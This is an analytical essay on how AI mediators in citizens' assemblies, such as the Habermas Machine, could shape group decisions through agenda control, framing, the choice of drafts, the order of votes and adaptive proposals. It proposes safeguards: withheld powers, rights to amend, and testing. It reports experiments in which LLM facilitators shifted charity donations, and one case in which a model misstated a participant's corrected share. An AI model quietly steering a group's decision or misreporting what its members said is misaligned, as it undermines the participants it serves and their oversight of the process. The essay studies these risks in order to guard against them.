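# Procedural safeguards on AI mediators: who controls the agenda and the framing in AI-assisted deliberation

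## Where an AI mediator shapes a group's decision

An AI mediator is a computer system that gathers a group's views, drafts statements or options from them, and returns the drafts for the group to discuss, revise or vote on. Nearly all current ones run on large language models. Researchers have tried one in a virtual citizens' assembly, where a representative sample of residents discusses public policy, and have proposed others for neighbourhood associations, school boards and the drafting of party platforms. The appeal is mostly practical, because trained facilitators are expensive, careful discussion among hundreds of people is hard to organise, and a language model turns many written opinions into a readable text in seconds.

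In any such process, someone or something has to decide what question the group answers, which comments belong together, which texts go to a vote and when discussion ends. A human chair makes these decisions in the open, and members can object. When software makes them, or its operators made them months earlier, members may not notice that there was a decision they could object to. The mediator's discretion is the set of choices that the rules leave to it. The agenda is the set of issues and options before the group and the order in which the group considers them.

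In a hypothetical case, a city owns the site of a closed hospital and convenes 100 residents, at 20 tables of five, to decide what to do with it. Housing, a park and a clinic all have supporters. The city cannot afford a facilitator at every table, so an AI mediator will collect the residents' opinions and write the statements.

### The Habermas Machine

The best-documented AI mediator is the Habermas Machine. Google DeepMind and academic partners named it after Jürgen Habermas, the theorist who proposed that rational people would come to agree if they deliberated under ideal conditions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) describes how it works and reports experiments with 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants communicate privately with the mediator and never with one another.

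In a session, five people receive a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and each has five minutes to write an opinion of 10 to 200 words. A generative model (a fine-tuned version of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters) then drafts 16 candidate group statements that try to express what all five could endorse. A much smaller reward model predicts how much each person would agree with each draft, based on the opinion that person wrote. The software turns these predictions into five rankings, counts them as ballots and keeps the winner. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) explains that the software runs this simulated election four times. The participants then rank the four winners themselves.

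The same counting rule picks one of the four statements. Participants write critiques of it, the models repeat the procedure with the critiques as extra input, and the group ranks a new set of statements. Finally, the group votes between the revised winner and the original one. Each question takes about 15 minutes. The operator can change the number of drafts, and *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2025) uses 32 as an example.

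The reward model learned from people who had ranked statements in earlier sessions. The researchers split each ranking into pairs and fitted a Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. Under it, person $i$ prefers statement $a$ to statement $b$ with probability

$$P_i(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r_i(a)}}{e^{r_i(a)} + e^{r_i(b)}}$$

where $r_i(a)$ is the score that the model gives statement $a$ for that person. Training also drew on participants' ratings of quality, but the score is mainly an estimate of agreement. Whether a statement is true or workable does not enter into it.

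The counting rule is the Schulze method, a form of ranked-choice voting. It compares every pair of statements by counting how many voters rank each above the other. A statement can defeat another directly or through a chain of pairwise wins, and the narrowest win in a chain determines its strength. Statement A ranks above B if the strongest chain from A to B is stronger than the strongest chain from B to A. The researchers chose this method because it prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.

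The data are from 2023, and the language model was already dated when the article appeared, so the results are best read as a record of an earlier system. In 75 groups of six, with 439 participants in all, one member acted as mediator, with some training and the promise of a bonus. The others preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%, a modest lead over mediators who were not professionals. The machine also wrote longer texts, about 126 words against 105, but its lead in endorsement remained after correcting for length. A separate panel of 155 raters found its statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarizing the opinions fairly.

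The full procedure, including critiques, involved 1,692 people in 349 groups. They preferred the revised statement to the first one in 64 to 68% of cases, depending on the cohort. Agreement within groups, measured by the gap between the shares on each side of the question, rose by about eight percentage points on average. In one cohort the proportion of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not change among 372 people who only read and rated one another's opinions. It did seem to rise when groups preferred a human mediator's statement to the machine's, so the private, back-and-forth procedure may matter more than the software. A virtual assembly of 200 people, representative of the UK population, met for three one-hour sessions and showed similar gains. On five of its nine questions, opinion shifted in a consistent direction across groups, and the researchers found no statistical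 link between those shifts and any slant in the machine's statements.

### One question from start to finish

If the city copies this design for the hospital site, the mediator, or whoever set it up, will make consequential choices at every step.

An AI mediator's influence begins with the question the group is asked. In the experiments, a language model generated 10,000 questions from 175 examples that the researchers had written, and human reviewers cut the list to about 5,500. Participants had no say in which questions they got. Asking the assembly "Should the city build housing on the hospital site?" instead of "What should the city do with the hospital site?" makes the clinic an objection to housing rather than one of the options.

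Participants will probably never see the mediator's objective. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) relays an argument by Palomo Hernández that the optimisation target, training data and aggregation method each imply a view of what deliberation is for. It also cites Volpe, who objects that Habermas himself did not treat consensus as the goal of deliberation. Tessler and colleagues had offered a partial answer in 2024, that a group statement need not express a single view and that people may endorse one that records a settled disagreement. A statement can do this, but their mediator's training rewarded endorsement, so such a statement succeeds only if people like it.

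How people are grouped can also shape the result. At a single table of five, the machine reads every opinion, but with 100 people somebody must merge the tables' results. Tessler and colleagues suggested in 2025 that this could work in layers: 1,000 residents at 100 tables of ten, then ten clusters of ten tables, then one text. They see an advantage in letting participants inspect the statements at every layer. The weakness is that, as with electoral districts, a minority can prevail if its members are concentrated in the right places. If each of the assembly's 20 tables counted equally and went with its own majority, 33 people could decide the outcome by holding three seats at each of 11 tables. With an added layer of four clusters of five tables, 27 people would be enough. The Habermas Machine blends texts instead of counting tables, so the effect would be weaker but also harder to spot.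 Random seating makes such a concentration very unlikely, but software that seats or clusters people by similarity of opinion could produce it unintentionally.

Sorting individual comments by theme raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale. The mediator could file a resident's request for sheltered flats with a nurse on site under housing or under the clinic. If it reports how many people raised each theme, the totals depend on such choices.

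The mediator then writes the drafts, and only a text that it drafts can win. With four elections of 16 drafts at each of 20 tables, it writes 1,280 drafts in the first round, of which the residents see 80. If all the drafts for a table propose housing around a small green, the people at that table cannot choose a clinic, however they rank the drafts. Tessler and colleagues conceded in 2025 that the original system had no special mechanism for producing a diverse slate and only prevented the model from offering the exact same statement twice. Chooi and colleagues ask whether 16 samples are enough to find common ground at all. A mediator can also influence the decision more subtly, by adding a proposal that no participant made.

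Most of the drafts are eliminated at the selection stage, where the reward model's predictions of how people would rank them are counted as votes. If the prediction for a resident is wrong, the wrong ballot is counted for her and she never finds out. Tessler and colleagues think such errors are more likely for people from under-represented groups, those who struggle to put their views into words, and those who write in non-standard English. People over 65 were also under-represented in the training sample, and in the hospital case they may well be the ones who most want a clinic. This stage deserves more attention than it usually gets, because when the researchers removed parts of the system, they found that the simulated election did the most to raise endorsement. Tessler and colleagues propose showing participants the predicted rankings so that they can correct them, or having the system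 ask a clarifying question when its prediction is uncertain. The counting rule is also a choice, and Chooi and colleagues point out that the Schulze method readily lets a slight majority override a minority.

The order of presentation matters less in this design than in most because participants rank all four statements together, though one statement still appears at the top of the screen. When an assembly has several linked issues, such as whether to sell the land and what to build on it, someone also has to decide which to take first.

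The city council will read a single summary, written in the first person plural, instead of the 100 opinions behind it. Tessler and colleagues worry that a machine's statements will tend to become short and bland when it needs a very large group to endorse them. They also note that when a text draws on 1,000 opinions, it is hard to check that the mediator did not invent some of them.

Someone also has to decide when to stop revising. The experiments allowed one round of critiques, fixed in advance, so the software did not make that decision. The stopping point still appears to matter, because participants preferred the second-round text to the first about two times in three, and the second gave minority opinions more weight. A mediator that chose when to stop could end at whichever draft suited its objective.

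Participants also have some influence, and not all of it is benign. The design assumes that people state their opinions sincerely, but Tessler and colleagues expect that some would learn to manipulate the result after repeated use. They call for adversarial testing for this problem and leave open who should train and run such a system.

### Agenda power and framing power

These choices influence a group in two ways. Agenda power is control over which issues and options come before the group and in what order. A mediator exercises it when it leaves the clinic out of the drafts, or puts the sale of the land to a vote before anyone has discussed its use. Framing power is control over how an issue is described, and so over which considerations come to mind. "Vacant public land" and "the neighbourhood's old hospital" describe the same plot, but the first phrase tends to make people think about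 development and the second about health care.

An organiser has to treat the agenda and the framing as separate problems because a remedy for one may not fix the other. Residents could write the whole list of options themselves and still vote based on the mediator's descriptions of them. A neutral description of housing and the park also does nothing for people who wanted the clinic if the clinic is not on the list.

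The political scientist William Riker called this way of winning heresthetics, which he describes in *The Heresthetics of Constitution-Making* (1984) as "the dynamic manipulation of the conditions of choice". Unlike rhetoric, which tries to change minds, a heresthetic manoeuvre leaves people's preferences as they are and rearranges the choice so that those preferences produce a different result. Riker's later book on agenda formation, quoted in *An Intellectual Odyssey*, describes the possible subjects of group decision as a "misty swamp" from which politicians extract the issues that a group will consider. Epstein and Shvetsova (2002) write in *Heresthetical Maneuvering on the U.S. Supreme Court* that losers can become winners by constructing the situation in which others choose.

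Framing can serve the same purpose. *Framing unpopular policies and creating policy winners* (Policy & Politics, 2018) describes how policy-makers who can neither persuade their audience nor accept the status quo can still win by presenting the policy along another dimension, one on which the public already holds favourable attitudes. A mediator that recast the hospital debate from land use to public health would do something similar, even if nobody designed it to.

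### Three blocs, three winners

The order of votes alone can decide an outcome, and the hospital site is enough to demonstrate it. Suppose one resident is ill and the other 99 fall into three blocs of 33:

- The first bloc prefers housing to the park and the park to the clinic.
- The second prefers the park to the clinic and the clinic to housing.
- The third prefers the clinic to housing and housing to the park.

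In a vote between housing and the park, housing wins 66 to 33, with the support of the first and third blocs. The park beats the clinic by the same margin, and the clinic beats housing by the same margin. This is a majority cycle, in which each option loses to some other option, so the question of what the majority wants has no answer until somebody chooses a procedure.

Now let the mediator take the options two at a time, with the winner of the first vote facing the option that remains.

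| First vote | Winner | Option introduced last | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing v. park | Housing | Clinic | Clinic |
| Park v. clinic | Park | Housing | Housing |
| Clinic v. housing | Clinic | Park | Park |

The option introduced last wins every time. No resident has changed her mind, every vote is honest and every majority is two to one.

If residents know one another's preferences and vote with later rounds in mind, the order of votes still determines the winner, but by a different rule. With the clinic held back for last, the first bloc can work out that a win for housing in the opening vote leads to the clinic, its worst outcome. It does better to vote for the park, which then beats the clinic. When all three blocs look ahead in this way, the first sequence in the table ends with the park, the second with the clinic and the third with housing.

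Ranking all the options at once, as the Habermas Machine does, removes the sequence of votes, so no one can steer the result by choosing their order. With three equal blocs, the Schulze method returns a three-way tie, which a tie-breaking rule must settle. If the sick resident recovers and joins the first bloc, housing wins outright. But a mediator that controls the slate can still change the winner by leaving out a losing option. If it never drafts a statement in favour of the park, the 100 residents choose between housing and the clinic, and the clinic wins by 66 to 34.

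This matters even if cycles are uncommon, and how often a real assembly would contain one is an open question. If everyone judged the options on a single scale, say from most to least built-up, and liked each option less the further it lay from their favourite, no cycle could arise. Riker argues that when a subject allows several standards of judgment, almost certainly no outcome beats all the others, though procedural rules can hold a result in place. The choice of a hospital site allows several standards, since people may judge it by rents, green space and waiting times.

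Riker's historical case is the US Constitutional Convention of 1787, where delegates spent the summer debating how to choose a president. In July they voted, seven states to four, for election by the national legislature over a system of electors. On 24 August John Rutledge of South Carolina, who favoured the legislature, moved that its two houses vote jointly. His motion passed, also by seven to four, but election by joint vote then only tied with the system of electors. Because the convention seemed deadlocked, it sent the question to a committee made up almost entirely of opponents of legislative election and their allies, and that committee devised the electoral college. Riker judged that election by the legislature would probably have survived without Rutledge's motion.

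The evidence for a true cycle is imperfect, since one of its three links is a tie and the membership of the delegations changed between July and August. The case is still relevant to AI mediators because Rutledge hurt his own side by introducing a new option, which changed the contest and led to a result he opposed. A language model that adds a helpful compromise to a list of drafts can have the same effect on an assembly, even if the model has no aim of its own. Safeguards therefore have to limit the choices themselves rather than rely on the good intentions of whoever built the system.

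### Which safeguard limits which choice

- Limits on delegation determine which procedural choices the mediator makes at all, above all the order of votes and the moment to stop.
- Tests before the event measure how far its drafting, selection and summaries move a group's decision.
- A right to strike or veto a candidate mediator gives participants a say over the model, and so over its objective and its predictions of their rankings.
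- An issue list under participants' control covers the question and the grouping of comments.
- Rotation deals with the order of presentation, and with wording where different participants see different descriptions.
- Competing mediators widen the set of drafts.
- Human review applies to the drafts before a vote and to the summary after it.
- Minority reports limit selection and summary, because a text that lost the count still reaches the reader.
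- Published prompts, model versions and logs let outsiders reconstruct the simulated elections and check who decided to stop, and when.

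## Deciding how much agenda control to leave with the mediator

The order of votes can decide a result, which is a reason to limit the mediator's control over the agenda. But giving the mediator no control and letting residents propose anything at any time is also risky. Political scientists showed in the 1970s that majority voting without limits on proposals can lead to almost any outcome. Somebody therefore has to hold some control, and the organiser must decide which parts of it a mediator can safely have.

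### Voting without any agenda control

Suppose the assembly has dropped the park and agreed to put both housing and a clinic on the hospital site. It still has to decide how much to spend on each. The 99 healthy residents form three new blocs of 33, and each bloc has a favourite plan, written as millions of pounds for housing and then for the clinic:

- The thrifty bloc wants (1, 1).
- The housing bloc wants (5, 2).
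- The clinic bloc wants (3, 6).

Each plan is a point on a graph, with housing on one axis and the clinic on the other. Of any two plans, each resident prefers the one closer in a straight line to their favourite. The current plan is (3, 2). Anyone may propose a replacement, which becomes the current plan if a majority votes for it.

| Plan | Blocs voting for it | Distance from thrifty bloc | Distance from housing bloc | Distance from clinic bloc |
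|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | Starting plan | 2.24 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| (5, 3) | Housing, clinic | 4.47 | 1.00 | 3.61 |
| (0, 5) | Thrifty, clinic | 4.12 | 5.83 | 3.16 |
| (4, 0) | Thrifty, housing | 3.16 | 2.24 | 6.08 |

Each change passes by 66 votes to 33. After three votes, the clinic is gone and all three blocs are further from their favourite plan than when they started.

This result doesn't depend on the particular numbers in the example. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved that when plans can differ in several dimensions, majority rule generally has no stable outcome. If voters simply back the plan they prefer in each vote, without anticipating later votes, whoever chooses the sequence of proposals can lead them to any plan. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal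 Voting Models*, showed that a chain of majority votes connects almost any two plans under two weak conditions: small changes to a plan make only small differences to how much people like it, and no two voters have the same preferences over nearby plans. (Each bloc in the example acts as a single voter.) McKelvey also pointed out that the chain can end at a plan that everyone likes less than some alternative, as happened to the assembly.

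These theorems describe what an agenda setter could do with full knowledge of the voters. Human chairs know much less, and it is far easier to move a group towards the middle of its members' views than away from it. But an AI mediator with a reward model estimates how every participant would rank every draft, so it is better able than most chairs to find a path away from the middle, whether or not anyone designed it to.

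### Deciding one issue at a time

Legislatures rarely wander like this. In *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models* (1979), Shepsle attributed this to rules that stop most possible proposals from reaching a vote. He looked at committees, the jurisdictions that give each committee its own subjects, and amendment control rules, which limit how the full body may change a committee's proposals. A germaneness rule, for instance, requires an amendment to concern the subject under discussion. Together with members' preferences, such rules can produce what Shepsle called a structure-induced equilibrium, an outcome that is stable because the rules limit which alternatives anyone may propose against it.

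Blocs could also try to stabilise a result by trading promises, but a rule that binds everyone is simpler. No court will enforce a promise between voters, and the blocs would have to foresee every later proposal that might upset their bargain.

A rule in the assembly could let each proposal change the housing money or the clinic money, but not both. The three blocs want 1, 3 and 5 for housing, so the middle amount, 3, beats any other. For the clinic they want 1, 2 and 6, and the middle amount is 2. The assembly settles on (3, 2).

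With free proposals, that plan would lose to (3.1, 1.6), which adds £100,000 for housing and takes £400,000 from the clinic. The thrifty bloc's distance falls from 2.24 to 2.18 and the housing bloc's from 2.00 to 1.94, so the change would pass by two to one, but the one-issue rule blocks it. Splitting it into two separate proposals wouldn't help. Both would fail, because only the housing bloc wants the extra housing money and only the thrifty bloc wants the clinic cut.

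However, the rule does not define what counts as an issue. The mediator could reasonably ask the assembly first how much to spend in total, and then how much more to spend on housing than on the clinic. The blocs' favourite totals are 2, 7 and 9, so the assembly chooses 7. Their favourite differences are 0, 3 and −3, so it chooses 0. The result is (3.5, 3.5), which costs £2 million more than the previous result.

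In a direct vote, the thrifty and housing blocs would choose (3, 2) over (3.5, 3.5). The one-issue rule prevents that vote because moving from one plan to the other changes both the total and the difference. So a mediator that obeys the rule can still change the result if it is free to define the issues.

The example also assumes that nobody's view of the clinic depends on how much housing the city builds. If some residents want a bigger clinic only when more homes are built nearby, their votes on the clinic will depend on whether housing has already come up, so the order of the issues will matter again.

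Separate votes can also make the overall result less coherent, by missing a compromise that everyone prefers to it. Suppose the city is considering a playground, a library and a garden, all smaller projects, and each of the three blocs wants £1 million for a different one and nothing for the other two. Taken one at a time, every project loses by two to one and the city builds nothing. If preferences again depend on straight-line distance, all three blocs would rather have given each project a third of a million pounds.

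A sensible exception is to allow a package covering several issues if three-quarters of participants support it. The shared package for the three projects would pass, but the (3.1, 1.6) proposal, with 66 of 99 votes, would not.

### When people vote on the rules

Riker (1980), in *Implications from the Disequilibrium of Majority Rule for the Study of Institutions*, doubted that rules could settle the matter for good. He called institutions "congealed tastes" and "unstable constants". In the assembly, once the thrifty and housing blocs realise that one list of issues leads to (3, 2) and the other to (3.5, 3.5), they have a reason to vote for the first list, and the clinic bloc has a reason to look for a third. People's preferences over plans become preferences over rules, and if majorities can cycle among plans, they can also cycle among rules.

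In practice, rules are harder to change than this suggests. Changing them often takes more than a simple majority, and members who try and fail may face consequences later. A new rule usually also has to beat the existing one, which leaves fewer alternatives that can succeed. Decades later, *The Rules of the Game* (Shepsle, 2016) described another response to Riker, which treats the rules as part of a wider equilibrium. On this view, a rule lasts because people find it in their interest to keep following it.

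A citizens' assembly that meets for one weekend has little of this protection. It has no old rules to fall back on, and a resident who will never see the others again has little to lose by trying to change the rules. Software that is allowed to redraw the issues between sessions can do so without penalty. The assembly should therefore adopt its rules before the mediator collects any opinions, when it is still hard to work out which rule favours which plan. Any later change should need the same three-quarters majority that a package needs.

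### The price of take-it-or-leave-it drafts

Limits on amendments bring stability, but they can go too far. If residents may only accept or reject what the mediator drafts, the mediator has a monopoly on proposals. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked out how much such a monopoly benefits the "setter", meaning whoever writes the proposal. Their analysis is now known as the setter model. Their setter was an official who wanted the largest budget voters would approve, such as a school superintendent who sincerely believes in schools.

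Take a single issue, the money for housing. If the vote fails, the city spends nothing. The median resident, the one in the middle when everyone lines up by favourite amount, wants £4 million. The mediator's drafts lean towards £10 million, perhaps because its training favoured ambitious plans. If residents dislike overspending and underspending equally, the median resident finds £8 million exactly as bad as nothing, because both are four away from her favourite. She will accept any amount below that, and half the assembly wants at least as much as she does. So the mediator can get almost £8 million. (Romer and Rosenthal assumed that a voter who is indifferent says yes, in which case it gets exactly 8.)

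In general, if $q$ is the amount that follows a rejection, $m$ the median resident's favourite and $s$ the setter's favourite, and $q \le m \le s$, the setter obtains

$$x = \min(s,\; 2m - q)$$

Under open amendment, somebody proposes £4 million, and no other amount can beat it. The residents have the same preferences in both cases, but allowing amendments halves the amount.

The formula also implies that a worse fallback helps the setter. If a failed vote left housing with £2 million instead of nothing, the mediator could get no more than £6 million, and with a fallback of £4 million it could get no more than the fallback. Romer and Rosenthal illustrated this with a highway department that must demolish an old bridge to build a new one. The worse the old bridge is, the more money voters approve for its replacement. If it is bad enough, they approve so much that every voter would have preferred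 a cheaper bridge. By the same logic, Romer and Rosenthal predicted that Oregon school districts would spend more if state law let them raise little or nothing without a vote, but they had not yet tested this.

So the fallback needs as much care as the drafts. If the council announces that it will sell the hospital site to the highest bidder unless the assembly agrees on a draft, residents who dread a sale will accept almost any draft. A tolerable fallback, such as leaving the site alone for a year, makes it easier for them to refuse a bad draft.

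Romer and Rosenthal did see an advantage in a controlled agenda, which always produces a decision and appears to keep the effort of deciding low. Open amendment gives a clear answer in this example only because there is one issue. With two or more, unlimited amendments again let votes move from one proposal to another without settling, so the right to amend works best together with the one-issue rule.

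It is uncertain how closely an AI mediator resembles this setter. Rosenthal (2012) acknowledges in *The Setter Model* that the model places very restrictive structure on politics. He writes that predicting an outcome requires knowing what the setter and the voters want, what the rules are, whether voters look ahead, and who has what information. An AI mediator's preference is the hardest of these to establish, because it may have no preferred amount, or one that nobody has noticed.

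The Habermas Machine lies between the two extremes, because participants can do more than vote yes or no, but the machine writes every statement. If all four of its statements recommended between £7 million and £8 million, ranking them would not bring the outcome any closer to the £4 million the median resident wants, and her critique would help only if the machine revised the statements in response.

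### Drafting in response to each vote

Shepsle and his colleague Barry Weingast showed in 1984 that if voters anticipate later rounds, a setter who announces a fixed sequence of proposals can no longer lead them to every possible outcome. But an AI mediator doesn't have to announce its proposals in advance, and can write each new draft after seeing the last vote. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) studied this situation and found that looking ahead often gives voters no protection.

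Their example has one setter, who does not vote, and four possible texts. These rankings for three voters fit it:

| | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setter | W | X | Y | Z |
| Voter 1 | Z | W | X | Y |
| Voter 2 | X | Y | Z | W |
| Voter 3 | Y | Z | W | X |

The group starts with text Z and has three rounds. In each round the setter proposes her favourite among the texts that would beat the current one in a straight vote, so she proposes Y, then X, then W. Everyone can foresee this sequence, but voters 1 and 3 still support Y in the first round because rejecting it would eventually lead to X, accepting it would lead to W, and both voters prefer W to X. They support the next two proposals for the same reason. The group ends with W, the setter's favourite, even though all three voters prefer Z. They would be better off rejecting every proposal, but none of them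 can count on the others to do so.

If the setter had to fix her proposals in advance, the best outcome she could get here would be X. Adapting them as she goes lets her get an outcome one step better for her.

Ali and colleagues show that, given enough rounds, an agenda setter always gets her favourite outcome if, for every other outcome, there is an alternative that both she and a majority prefer. In the standard model of policies as points in space, this condition almost always holds with three or more dimensions. A mediator could therefore gain power by adding a third question to a two-issue debate, even if nobody disagrees about it. Side payments also give the setter this power, and three rounds are then enough under simple majority rule.

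A known deadline also gives the agenda setter more power, because it removes a severe constraint that applies when negotiations have no end, which is that the group can always reconsider. An assembly has to finish, so it cannot avoid this problem entirely, but it can stop the mediator from adding issues or rounds and let residents make their own proposals. If the mediator and residents take turns, the mediator should not make the final proposal. Ali and colleagues cite an earlier model of spending bills in which proposers take turns and the last one is effectively a dictator.

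When the issues are simple enough that a majority would block further changes, an agenda setter can sometimes get a result it likes better by committing to a fixed sequence than by adapting. Someone other than the mediator should therefore write the sequence.

### Help that leaves the options alone

Two experiments from 2026 suggest that a mediator can still be useful when the organiser gives it no control over the options or the votes.

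Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 groups of three strangers to choose the best of three job candidates in a text chat. Each candidate had ten attributes. All three members knew four of them, and each member privately knew two more. The right choice was the candidate with the most "exceptional" ratings, but each member's information pointed to a different candidate, so a group could identify the best one only by pooling that information. Groups tend to do this badly because they keep discussing what everyone already knows.

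In two of the three conditions, a language model followed the chat. After each message, it scored three interventions from 0 to 100 for how much they would help: a summary of the discussion, a nudge to a quiet member, and a devil's advocate message in favour of another option. If the highest score was above 70, the model sent that message, either to the whole group or privately to one member. The model had no access to the candidates' ratings or the right answer.

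Without facilitation, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) chose correctly, compared with 26 of 46 (56.5%) with it, and the latter figure was the same for public and private messages. Groups that received public messages also revealed more private facts about the right candidate (an average of 2.3, against 1.7), and participants rated the public version more favourably.

The gain is large but imprecisely estimated. With facilitation, the odds of a correct decision were 2.69 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 6.28). A group counted as correct only if all three members picked the right candidate, and facilitation made unanimity much more common. Some of the improvement may therefore come from persuading the last member to agree, which is less obviously a benefit in an assembly with real disagreements. Córdova and colleagues did not compare the model with trained human facilitators, and they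 leave open whether it would help on questions with no correct answer, such as where to put the hospital.

The second experiment used political questions and kept the AI out of the discussion. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, assigned 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three to one of three activities. Some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they thought, what they knew and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video. Each group then discussed a policy, such as police use of live facial recognition.

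Discussions after the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than discussions after the video on an index of qualities such as justification and respect for other views. This means about 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group. The advantage over written reflection was 0.27 standard deviations. Nearly all the benefit came from groups whose members disagreed, and written reflection alone produced no detectable improvement.

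These effects are modest and concern the quality of the conversation, and a better conversation does not necessarily lead to a better decision. The same language model ran the reflection and scored the discussions, although the researchers checked its scores against a second model and human ratings of 108 messages.

The chatbot affected opinions. After the reflection stage, 30.1% of its users had changed their rating of the policy, compared with 17.4% of those who watched the video. By the end of the discussion, however, the average size and direction of the changes were similar in all three conditions. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot did not systematically steer people. This is encouraging, but the chatbot was instructed to remain neutral, and another model or prompt could produce different results.

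### Sorting the mediator's powers

Both experiments left the options and the voting rules alone, and the models of agenda control show why that matters. The mediator should not have a power if a participant could not undo its choice before it affects the result. Among the remaining powers, the mediator may have those that put content in front of the group, such as a draft, a summary or a new option, as long as participants have a right to amend what it produces. The organiser can delegate the rest outright.

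| Treatment | Powers |
|---|---|
| Delegate | Inviting quiet members to speak; asking reflection questions, with the same instructions for everyone; keeping time on a fixed schedule |
| Delegate with a right to amend | Drafting statements; summarising; grouping comments; suggesting options or counterarguments |
| Withhold | Defining the issues; ordering the votes; limiting amendments; choosing the counting rule; setting the number of rounds; choosing the fallback |

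The right to amend should let participants do more than comment. They should be able to put their own wording to a vote against the mediator's, without the mediator rewriting it first. If each of the 20 tables proposes one amendment and each amendment takes five minutes, the assembly needs an extra hour and forty minutes. Requiring ten signatures per amendment, and letting each resident sign only one, limits this to ten amendments and 50 minutes. A higher threshold would save more time but could shut out the small groups that most need the right.

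Organisers can also move a power from the bottom row to the middle one by giving participants a way to reverse it. For example, the Habermas Machine's simulated elections eliminate most drafts before anyone sees them. This is currently a power to withhold, because a resident cannot restore a draft she does not know about. If any two members of a group could add their own text to the final ranking, organisers could keep the simulated elections, and a group that wanted a clinic could still vote for one even if the machine had eliminated every draft that proposed it.

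## Testing how far a mediator moves a group's decision

Even a mediator that only summarises the discussion can change what a group decides. To measure this effect, an organiser has to compare groups that used the mediator with groups that did not. Researchers have made this comparison with real money at stake.

### The charity experiment

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked 879 online participants, in groups of three, to divide $7,200 among nine charities. Each group completed three rounds, with three different charities in each. Members divided the budget privately, discussed it in a text chat for up to five minutes, and then divided it privately again. Groups that agreed more closely had more influence on the final donations.

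In the first part of the experiment, 68 groups had one round with each of three models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini), all using the same short prompt. In the second, 225 groups had one round with no facilitator and two with Gemini, which was prompted to summarise the discussion in one round and to step in when it detected a problem, such as hasty agreement or a silent member, in the other. The order of the conditions was random.

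The main outcome was how much closer the members' private divisions became, on a scale from 0 to 100. They converged by an average of 28.9 points without a facilitator, 31.8 with the summarising prompt and 26.4 with the problem-spotting prompt. None of these differences was statistically significant. Facilitation had little room to help, because more than half of the discussions without it ended in perfect agreement. Córdova and colleagues found more consensus with facilitation, but their task was harder.

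The facilitator affected where the money went. Groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with the problem-spotting prompt than without a facilitator, and 3.8 points less with the summarising prompt. The average share in a three-way split is 33%, so the larger shift is about a sixth of a typical allocation.

Transcripts suggest one way the facilitators may have moved decisions. They often restated a split that one participant had mentioned, which made an unusual suggestion look like a formal proposal. In one discussion, a participant had given half the money to each of two animal charities and nothing to an orphans' charity, but was willing to change. Gemini put this split to the group, and all three members accepted it within about half a minute. Gemini had also invited them to argue for the orphans' charity, but nobody did. In another group, GPT-5 mini opened with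 three splits of its own, and one participant picked one of them. The model later counted another member's share for a rainforest charity as 40% after that person had corrected it to 20%, and time ran out seconds later.

Parisi and colleagues chose their sample size to measure consensus, and describe the results on steering and participation as exploratory. Testing nine charities with two prompts gave 18 chances to find a shift, although the number of tests is unlikely to explain the one for the Global Fund for Women (p < 0.001). A bigger concern is that each group discussed each charity only once, which leaves about 75 groups per condition for any one charity. Members of a three-person group tend to give similar answers after talking, so a significance test that counted them separately would overstate the certainty. The researchers also report that Gemini increased donations to an animal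 welfare charity in the first part of the experiment, but the evidence for this shift is weaker because that part had no rounds without a facilitator.

It is also unclear whether shifts of this size would occur at a weekend assembly. Participants would have more time to question a facilitator's summary than they do in five minutes, but the facilitator would also have more opportunities to influence them.

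### What satisfaction and agreement scores miss

Participants preferred having a facilitator, and in 196 comments they praised the AI for including people. But participation did not become more equal. The variance in the number of messages per member was 2.22 without a facilitator, 2.39 with the summarising prompt and 2.14 with the other prompt, and these differences were within the margin of error. Participants also sent slightly fewer messages when the AI was present, 14 per round instead of 15.

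The evidence that participants preferred the facilitated process is stronger than the evidence that they trusted it more. Parisi and colleagues write that participants trusted it more, but their published questionnaire has no question about trust, and average satisfaction was 4.5 out of 5 in all three conditions.

An organiser who looked only at satisfaction and agreement would have missed the shift in donations and concluded that the facilitator was popular and harmless. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that an AI facilitator changed how much information groups shared but made no meaningful difference to how participants rated the experience. People can also trust a mediator because they misunderstand how it works. According to MINT Research's *Letter in Science (2025)*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argued in a letter to *Science*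 that participants may have seen the Habermas Machine as objective because they misunderstood design choices such as its ranking method.

The test for bias in the Habermas Machine study had a different weakness. Every group in the study's virtual assembly used the machine, so nobody knows how opinions would have moved without it. During the assembly, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%. To check whether the machine had caused such shifts, Tessler and colleagues used software to place every opinion and statement on a scale from disagreement to agreement. They then counted how many of each group's statements leaned further towards agreement than the group's median opinion. This count was not significantly related to the shifts in opinion, but the estimate was positive and imprecise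 (0.11, with a standard error of 0.07), so the machine may still have had some influence.

### Testing the texts first

The cheapest first step is to test the mediator's texts before recruiting any groups. The organiser runs the same opinions through several models or prompts and measures which way each one shifts those opinions.

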